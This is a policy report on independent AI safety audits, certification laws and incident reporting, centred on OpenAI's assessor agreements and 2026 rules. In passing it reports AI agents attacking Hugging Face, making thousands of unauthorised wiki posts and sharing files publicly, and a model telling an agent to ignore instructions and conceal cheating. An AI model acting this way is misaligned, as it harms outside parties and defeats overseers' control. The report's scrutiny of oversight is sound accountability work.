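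Apollo's agreement has the most detailed publication rules. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot remove information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can check for themselves. It has also said it will list the questions it could not assess.

The rules are tighter for what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. Some rule like this is reasonable because employees can be wrong, but it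 gives the company the most control over claims that documents do not support, and interviews are most useful for those claims.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. As calculated earlier, 15 independent interviews could expose most false statements, but they might expose almost none if the company picks all 15 employees.

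### The pledge of employee-like access

In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, although OpenAI's announcement mentions that both Transluce and Apollo have access to researchers. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of the assessors' teams.

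Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made some of the sharpest criticisms. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI apparently fired them on the grounds that they had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Tomek Korbak, who had been the investigators' technical contact, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why they had to after Altman's promise.

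The published terms support the fired employees' main point, even if those employees hold a grudge. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could also affect the assessments, because an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably be more careful about what to tell the next assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the programme to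 its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding than Altman's pledge.

The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it does not explain why Altman promised more. A narrow assessment can still produce unwelcome results. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The four new assessments may find similar problems.

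Their omissions are more worrying. As thezvi notes, none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor looking for misbehaviour in one training run might not learn that managers had overruled a safety team about another. A company that chooses the questions can leave out the ones it expects to fail, and every published answer could still be accurate. By late November, OpenAI had not announced broader terms.

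### Dependence without a fee

Many evaluators are non-profits, and donations can free them from relying on fees from the companies they assess. In August 2026, METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. This could pay for about 70 moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audits at the lowest cost that Brundage and colleagues estimated. Money is therefore probably not the main way METR depends on the companies it assesses.

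Access is much harder to replace than a fee, which a donor can cover, because only OpenAI can let an evaluator study its unreleased models. METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI relied on informal arrangements in which the companies provided some non-public access and free computing credits, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need a developer's cooperation to see its future models may face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off.

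The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of this pressure. OpenAI first planned for two days on site, but the visit grew to six days over three trips. The investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. METR and Redwood then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from these changes and OpenAI's redaction of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

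This was a sincere and defensible concern, since a harsh report that ends all future access could leave the public knowing less. But it still biases the report in the developer's favour, whether or not any money changes hands. Because the investigators were open about the concern, readers can allow for the bias, though they can't tell how large it is. They can reasonably assume that the facts in the report are right and that a writer with no access to lose would have described some of them more severely.

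Some of the companies' proposed protections for trade secrets would increase this dependence. According to Reuters, they discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second rule would make it harder to carry secrets to a rival, but it would also make each evaluator's work depend on the goodwill of a single company and stop any one evaluator from comparing practices at two labs.

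Evaluators may also judge work they helped to produce. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its support for AI companies in developing their safety policies. An organisation that helped write a policy may be slow to notice what the policy lacks. METR has good reason to keep giving advice, because few others know as much about the subject, but someone else should assess whether the policies are good enough.

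### A small circle of evaluators

Critics also say that evaluators belong to one ideological circle, whose members tend to think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, mostly in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the field's main coordinating body, are all in the United States and Britain. Evaluators also help write the rules for their own assessments. METR staff contributed to the AEF-1 standard, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write Brundage and colleagues' proposal.

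If evaluators are inclined to worry, their warnings are somewhat weaker evidence and their reassurances are stronger evidence. METR's agreement that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk from automated research would then be stronger evidence than the same conclusion from an industry consultant. But evaluators work in a small field, and they may also have friends and former colleagues at the companies they assess, or hope to work there one day. These ties encourage leniency, and outsiders can't tell which influence is stronger in a given report.

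Blind spots that evaluators share may matter more than either bias. Assessments based on non-public information from developers mostly cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deception by models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture. Evaluators with other backgrounds, such as accident investigators or psychiatrists, might look for different problems.

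Shared assumptions also make several audits weaker evidence than they seem. If three auditors each miss 10% of unsafe systems and their mistakes are independent, all three will pass only one unsafe system in 1,000. But if half of each auditor's misses come from a danger that none of them thinks to look for, all three will pass about 50 in 1,000. OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, which reduces the overlap but also means that each conclusion depends largely on one team.

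### Proposed remedies

Central payment is the simplest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that hires the auditors, or governments and donors could finance it. This would stop a developer from withholding payment after a bad report. However, audits of AI companies differ greatly in size, and an auditor on a flat fee has a reason to do as little as possible unless someone checks the work. Users could also pay, as investors do for some credit ratings. They have more reason than developers to want accurate reports, but once a report is public, a user such as a hospital can read it for free and leave others to pay for the next one.

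A fund would not solve the problem of access or stop a company from choosing a friendly auditor. Random assignment would take that choice away from the company, and would also prevent a developer from trying several auditors and publishing only a pass. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same work, but AI has few, and perhaps only one or two with the right expertise for a particular risk. A practical version might assign an auditor at random from a short list of qualified organisations and let the developer object only for stated reasons, such as the auditor's ties to a competitor.

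Repeat checks could work in AI if developers kept an exact copy of the model that the first auditor examined. A second team would then rerun a random fifth of the tests, and the first auditor would not know in advance which ones. This should discourage careless or dishonest work, but it would not reveal a danger that both teams overlooked or a model the developer hid from both.

Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions, so that evaluators are not tempted to please a future employer and former employees do not audit their own past decisions. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. The main drawback of a long ban is that it could leave audits to people who know much less, because the field has only a few hundred specialists and those who have worked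 inside an AI company are often the best at finding problems there. A narrower rule might bar evaluators only from joining or assessing a company they had recently dealt with.

Rules about individual auditors are unlikely to be enough to prevent false reports. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could work for the same plant, but auditors still filed false reports because each new auditor had the same reasons to please the client.

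More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that sets out minimum conditions for their work: control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These conditions address the problem directly, but evaluators have little power to enforce them while companies can choose other evaluators. They would have more power if all the leading evaluators refused to work without these conditions, though a company could still turn to a less demanding newcomer.

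Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the board that has overseen auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Such a body could require standard contracts, so that evaluators would not each have to bargain for the right to publish. It could also read unredacted reports and judge whether the redactions were fair. But it would need specialists from the same small field as the auditors it oversees, and strict accreditation could keep out newcomers who might correct the blind spots that people in that field share.

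An overseer also needs its own evidence about which auditors are wrong. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but it thought the audit reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. The repeat measurements provided that evidence. For AI, an overseer with a budget to repeat checks and plant flaws for auditors to find would probably do more good than one that only inspected auditors' paperwork.

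All these remedies also require developers to take part. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, about 30% of the plants in the trial filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, and others chose to risk the penalty.

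## What laws and certificates require auditors to check

Developers can refuse a voluntary audit, so some governments have begun to require audits or set rules for them. These rules differ in what the auditor must check, so two companies that call themselves "audited" may have passed very different tests.

### Policy, standard or safety

An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own policy, whether it meets a standard someone else wrote, or whether its system is safe. Suppose a developer promises in its policy to test how well every new model can help with cyberattacks. An auditor checking whether the developer followed the policy looks for records of those tests. An outside standard might also specify which tests to run and what score requires extra safeguards. An auditor judging safety would have to estimate whether the model would help a real attacker, regardless of what the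 policy or standard requires.

A developer can follow its own policy exactly and still release a dangerous model if the policy is poor. It can also break the policy without creating any danger, for example by testing a harmless model a week late. The developer cannot lower an outside standard, but that standard may be out of date or leave out a danger.

The table compares the main rules for audits and certificates.

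| Rules | Who | Against what | By whom | How often | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The law's requirements, including the developer's own policy | Independent auditor the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to have an audit | Compliance with state law | Registered auditors from 2029 | No set interval | Details of auditors, not their reports |
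| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Tests of severe risks, with limits the developer sets | Qualified outside evaluators | With the risk assessment of a new model, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Whether controls work "as intended" | Outside auditor or evaluator | No set interval | No stated duty to publish |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that apply | Requirements for managing AI | Certification body | Usually yearly | Usually only the certificate |
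| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | Independent auditor | Yearly | Summary of results |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York already had safety laws for such companies, but Illinois went further by requiring audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had pushed for an audit requirement in both earlier laws, but neither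 final version included one.

The audit covers one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its written policy for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also produce a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

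The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant would therefore learn almost nothing from this audit about whether the assistant's diagnoses are right.

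Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying, which would make it harder for a second auditor to repeat the work. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

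The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy allows. The audit provisions also entitle the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General only to a redacted copy, so officials may have to judge a redaction by the developer's description of what it removed.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue, so the publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

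Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but detailed auditing standards for frontier AI still did not exist in early 2026. According to MultiState, there is roughly a year and a half between the law's passage and the first audits to build the necessary expertise. If standards are still missing in 2028, each auditor will have to decide what "substantially" means, and a developer can hire whichever auditor interprets it most generously.

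### How a weak policy can pass

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model. But the Act only requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject, and sets no minimum level of safety.

One developer might promise to hold back any model that can complete half the steps of a serious cyberattack, while another promises to hold back only models that can complete the whole attack unaided. If a model can complete 70% of the steps, the first developer must withhold it to pass an audit of whether it kept its promise, but the second can release it and still pass.

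Because the Act penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, ambitious promises also carry more legal risk than vague ones. Suppose 80% of developers with demanding frameworks comply fully, compared with 95% of those with undemanding frameworks, which are easier to keep. A developer with a demanding framework is then slightly less likely to have a clean audit (a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84). Someone who initially gave a 50% probability that a developer's framework was demanding should lower it to about 46% after learning only that the developer had passed.

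Readers can know more than that, because the framework is public. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A compliance audit is useful to someone who has read the framework and thinks it is good, since their remaining doubt is whether the developer follows it. Without an audit, a careless developer could copy a rival's excellent policy and ignore it. But few buyers will read the framework, and they can't tell from the word "audited" how strict it is.

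Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points out that big accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The comparison is fair regarding auditors' incentives, but companies cannot write their own accounting rules. If a company could define profit for itself, it would get its accounts approved much more easily.

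### California

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The text explicitly provides that developers do not have to use them and that publishing the criteria does not mean the state endorses any AI system. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary.

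A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the law with two sets of standards that the final law doesn't include. The minimum standard would have covered whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced standard whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. The advanced standard would have let a careful developer distinguish itself from one that merely obeyed the law.

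Under the 2025 version, courts would also have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit but does not settle it. The law mentions that an audit took place but not what it found, so courts will have to decide how much a bad result counts.

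The companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may therefore not count, even though it bears more directly on safety than an audit of internal controls does.

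To register, auditors supply information such as their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate. The law also sets rules on competence and independence, but it does not require applicants to prove that they can find faults. A test with planted flaws, like those in the auditing games, would be much better evidence of that ability than a description of up to 500 words.

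The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access. A hospital considering a Californian supplier could reasonably ask to see that part first.

Other states may follow. The Transparency Coalition reports that Virginia has ordered a legislative commission to study how to license independent AI auditors, and that the study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

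### The EU code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to requiring a check of the model itself. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

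A signatory can skip outside evaluators in two main cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full assessment. The second is when the signatory searched early enough but could not find a qualified evaluator, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it means a developer can skip outside testing because evaluators are scarce, even though that scarcity is a reason to have less confidence in the model.

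Under the code, signatories define their own levels of risk and justify which ones they consider acceptable, so there is no common limit. Even if an outside evaluator provides good evidence about what a model can do, the developer still decides whether that is too dangerous.

Signatories send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers, a detailed report on each model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. They publish at most a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can therefore compare developers' limits, which buyers usually cannot do.

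### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other layers.

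Under the AI accord, as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". In practice, the company decides what is intended. A monitor designed to catch only attempts to steal the company's data operates as intended if it catches those attempts, even if it misses every attack on outsiders. Elsewhere in the accord, the companies promise controls to ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An auditor could use that promise as a stricter criterion, but the wording does not require it.

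Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The signed text also doesn't set a timetable for audits or require companies to publish the results, so a company could keep its promise with one narrow, confidential audit. The accord's main value may be that six rivals have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their controls, which makes it harder for any of them to oppose a stricter law on principle. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

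### Management-system certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. To get a certificate, the organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, document its controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body checks this, usually with a full audit every three years and shorter ones in the years between.

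A company cannot rewrite this standard, which is set by an outside body, but much of it requires the company to set its own objectives and pursue them methodically. The standard has no maximum error rate and no list of requests a model must refuse. Suppose one company selling a medical chatbot tolerates dangerous advice in one answer out of 100, and another tolerates it in one out of 100,000. Both could in principle earn the certificate if they document their reasons, test against their limits and act on the results.

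The certificate also covers only the part of the organisation within its stated scope, which the organisation proposes. Buyers should check that the scope includes the product they want.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In 2026, METR found that the public version of one of Anthropic's risk reports understated how much the company's research had sped up. These facts are compatible, because a company can have a sound procedure for writing risk reports and still judge poorly what to publish.

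A certificate of this kind is still some evidence about the developer, because a company with no records and no one in charge of risk would struggle to pass, and a company that looks for faults systematically will probably find more of them. The certificate is much weaker evidence about a particular model. Treating it as proof that the model behaves well would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

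### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of some AI systems for longer than any of these governments has. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

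The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. The audit also leaves out age and disability and does not examine whether the tool picks good employees, so an audited tool may still be biased or ineffective.

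For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If only 20 of the 391 used a covered tool, 90% of those required to publish did so, but if 200 used one, only 9% did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or the law does not apply to it.

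Employers with poor results also have a reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Fines run from a few hundred dollars to $1,500 per violation, while publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

Enforcement did little to change this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. As in Gujarat, a second check found far more than the first, although the law may turn out not to cover some of the potential cases.

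The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants cannot easily complain about a tool they don't know about, and some employers left out the notice that should tell them about it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave developers less room to decide that the law does not cover them. From 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, anyone can compare the list with the reports on developers' websites, and a missing report would be a clear warning sign. A developer that never files would be harder to notice, but only a few companies are large enough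 to be covered, and most are well known.

### How people read labels

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI systems with and without a label showing that an auditor had approved them. The label increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. A misleading label would also do the most harm in those cases.

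In the interviews, participants thought labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but were less convinced that labels could address worries about how well the model performs. This distinction is sensible, since a company's data practices are easier to check against a list than its model's performance. But the study measured whether labels raise trust, not whether they raise it only for systems that deserve it, so a label that any developer could buy might have had the same effect.

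Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, with sites that did not. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little to verify what applicants told it, and the seal was most useful to sites that visitors had reason to doubt. The seal therefore had a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that it was evidence against trusting a site.

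California's AB 1405 will soon require AI auditors to display their registration number clearly in all their advertising, where it will look like a seal of approval. The statement that registration is not a state endorsement has to appear only on the agency's website, where few of the auditors' customers are likely to see it.

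## How safety track records are compiled

A track record could show buyers how an AI system has behaved in use. This is closer to what they want to know than the information in a certificate or registration number, which at best shows what an auditor checked. But someone has to notice each failure, decide that it counts and write it down, and with AI systems that is usually the developer.

### What a usable record contains

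Suppose a company reports that its diagnostic assistant had four incidents last year. Readers can't interpret that number unless the company defines an incident. Four harmed patients would be much worse than four wrong suggestions that doctors caught in time. A good record should still include such near misses, because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes.

Buyers also need to know the exposure, which is the amount of use that the incident count covers. Four incidents in 2,000 scans is one in 500, while four in 2 million is one in 500,000. The record should name the version of the system, because last year's model may have behaved differently from its replacement. It should also give the severity of each incident, so that a missed tumour doesn't count the same as a misspelt name. Someone other than the company must be able to check the record, for example by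 comparing the company's list with hospitals' own records.

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how hard it looks for them and how much it tells the public:

published incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

A developer that has 40 incidents, notices 90% of them and discloses 90% of those will publish about 32. One that has 100 incidents, notices 40% and discloses 30% of those will publish 12. If customers use both systems equally, the more dangerous one will appear safer.

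None of the main sources of incident data meets all these requirements. The table compares two public databases, OpenAI's voluntary reports and three sets of reporting rules, one of which covers automated vehicles.

| Source | What counts | Exposure | Version | Severity | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm | No | If the press names it | If the press describes it | Editors, using published reports |
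| OECD monitor | Harm, or a plausible risk of it | No | If the press names it | Broad categories | Mostly software, using news articles |
| OpenAI's misalignment reports | Unintended behaviour that OpenAI decides to disclose | No | Varies | Described case by case | OpenAI's own teams |
| California SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | No | Not required | Partly, through the definition | State officials |
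| EU code of practice | Serious harm or a serious security breach | No | Yes | Yes | The EU's AI Office |
| US order on automated vehicles | Crashes with automation in use | No | Yes, but companies can keep it secret | Yes | The road-safety regulator |

### Databases built from news reports

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that automates more of this work, using software to find relevant news articles and group them by event. It separates incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, from hazards, in which AI plausibly could have.

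Both databases depend on what journalists choose to cover. A death linked to a famous chatbot will probably make the news, but a little-known program that wrongly refuses benefits to a few hundred people may not. Coverage also changes over time. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or more reporters may be writing about it. Nobody can tell which without figures on how much AI is used. If use quadrupled over the same year, reported incidents per use would have halved.

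These databases are more useful for learning what can go wrong than how often it does. A tester can read about a failure in one system and look for it in others.

### What developers disclose

Incident databases describe what happened in real use but rarely record how much the system was used, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. Developers' system cards often do report rates. OpenAI, for example, replayed its staff's coding tasks and reported the share that raised serious flags. But system cards mostly describe tests that the developer designed and scored before release.

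OpenAI began regularly publishing reports of misbehaviour by its AI after outsiders exposed an incident it had not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 unauthorised posts on DSEwiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI knew about the posts but said it had not disclosed them because they were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. A track record compiled from OpenAI's own disclosures would therefore have omitted the posts.

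On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases. In one, an unreleased model told an agent during training to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate it and consider whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including some in which OpenAI may have to notify another organisation, have no deadline, so the cases that matter most to outsiders could take the longest to appear.

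OpenAI warned that the six reports were not a full account of known cases and should not be taken as evidence of how often models misbehave. The warning is fair, but it means nobody can use the reports as a track record, because a company that knew of 600 cases could have published the same six as a company that knew of only those six.

### Reports the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit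 it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

An AI agent can therefore break into another company's servers without causing an incident the developer must report. Pho (2026) points out in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That change would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not the wiki posts, which exposed no obvious secrets.

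The reporting deadline also has a gap, because it starts only when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that doesn't look may never discover one. The enacted text, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, gives developers 15 days from discovery, although a California Assembly analysis of the bill described the deadline as 15 days from the incident. If a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an authority within 24 hours.

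Buyers will learn little from these reports. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that from 2027 the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, so nobody outside government will be able to tell which developer had the incidents. A careful developer would get no credit for its record and could look bad, along with the rest of the industry, because of one careless company. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false or misleading statements.

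The EU code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for first reports to the AI Office, depending on the harm. It covers serious security breaches as well as injuries, so it covers more than California's law. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' posts is not clearly either one. The EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, to report serious incidents to national authorities once the rules for those systems apply.

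Since 2021, a standing order from the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or certain driver-assistance systems were on within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency publishes data on each crash, including the company's name and the severity of any injuries. Companies can ask it to keep the software version and the written description of the crash confidential.

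NHTSA warns against using these data to rank companies. The reports do not include miles driven, and two companies may report the same crash. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their vehicles, while others learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so better monitoring can make a company look worse. In 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, which could reduce later counts even if driving became no safer.

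### The Cruise crash

Even a mandatory report can leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise reported the crash promptly, but its first written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

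Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had connection problems, and that they had not pointed out the dragging themselves. The firm blamed poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In a settlement with federal prosecutors, it also admitted submitting a false report and paid a further $500,000.

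A count of crashes would have been correct throughout, because Cruise did report one crash. But regulators could learn most about the software from the missing detail, that the taxi pulled over with a person underneath it. A human driver caused the first collision, and many cars would have been unable to avoid the second, but the taxi's software alone made it pull over.

Regulators discovered the omission within weeks because the crash happened on a public street and there was a video. Misbehaviour by AI agents is easier to miss. Outsiders discovered the wiki posts because the wiki kept its edit history, and Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems. If an agent disables a monitor inside its developer's own network, the developer may hold the only evidence.

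### Delays between events and disclosures in 2026

Several AI incidents became public only months after they happened. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives dates for two of OpenAI's six cases, which the table compares with three other incidents.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source | October 2025 | 16 September 2026, about 11 months later | OpenAI |
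| OpenAI agents shared task files through the public internet | April 2026 | 16 September 2026, about five months later | OpenAI |
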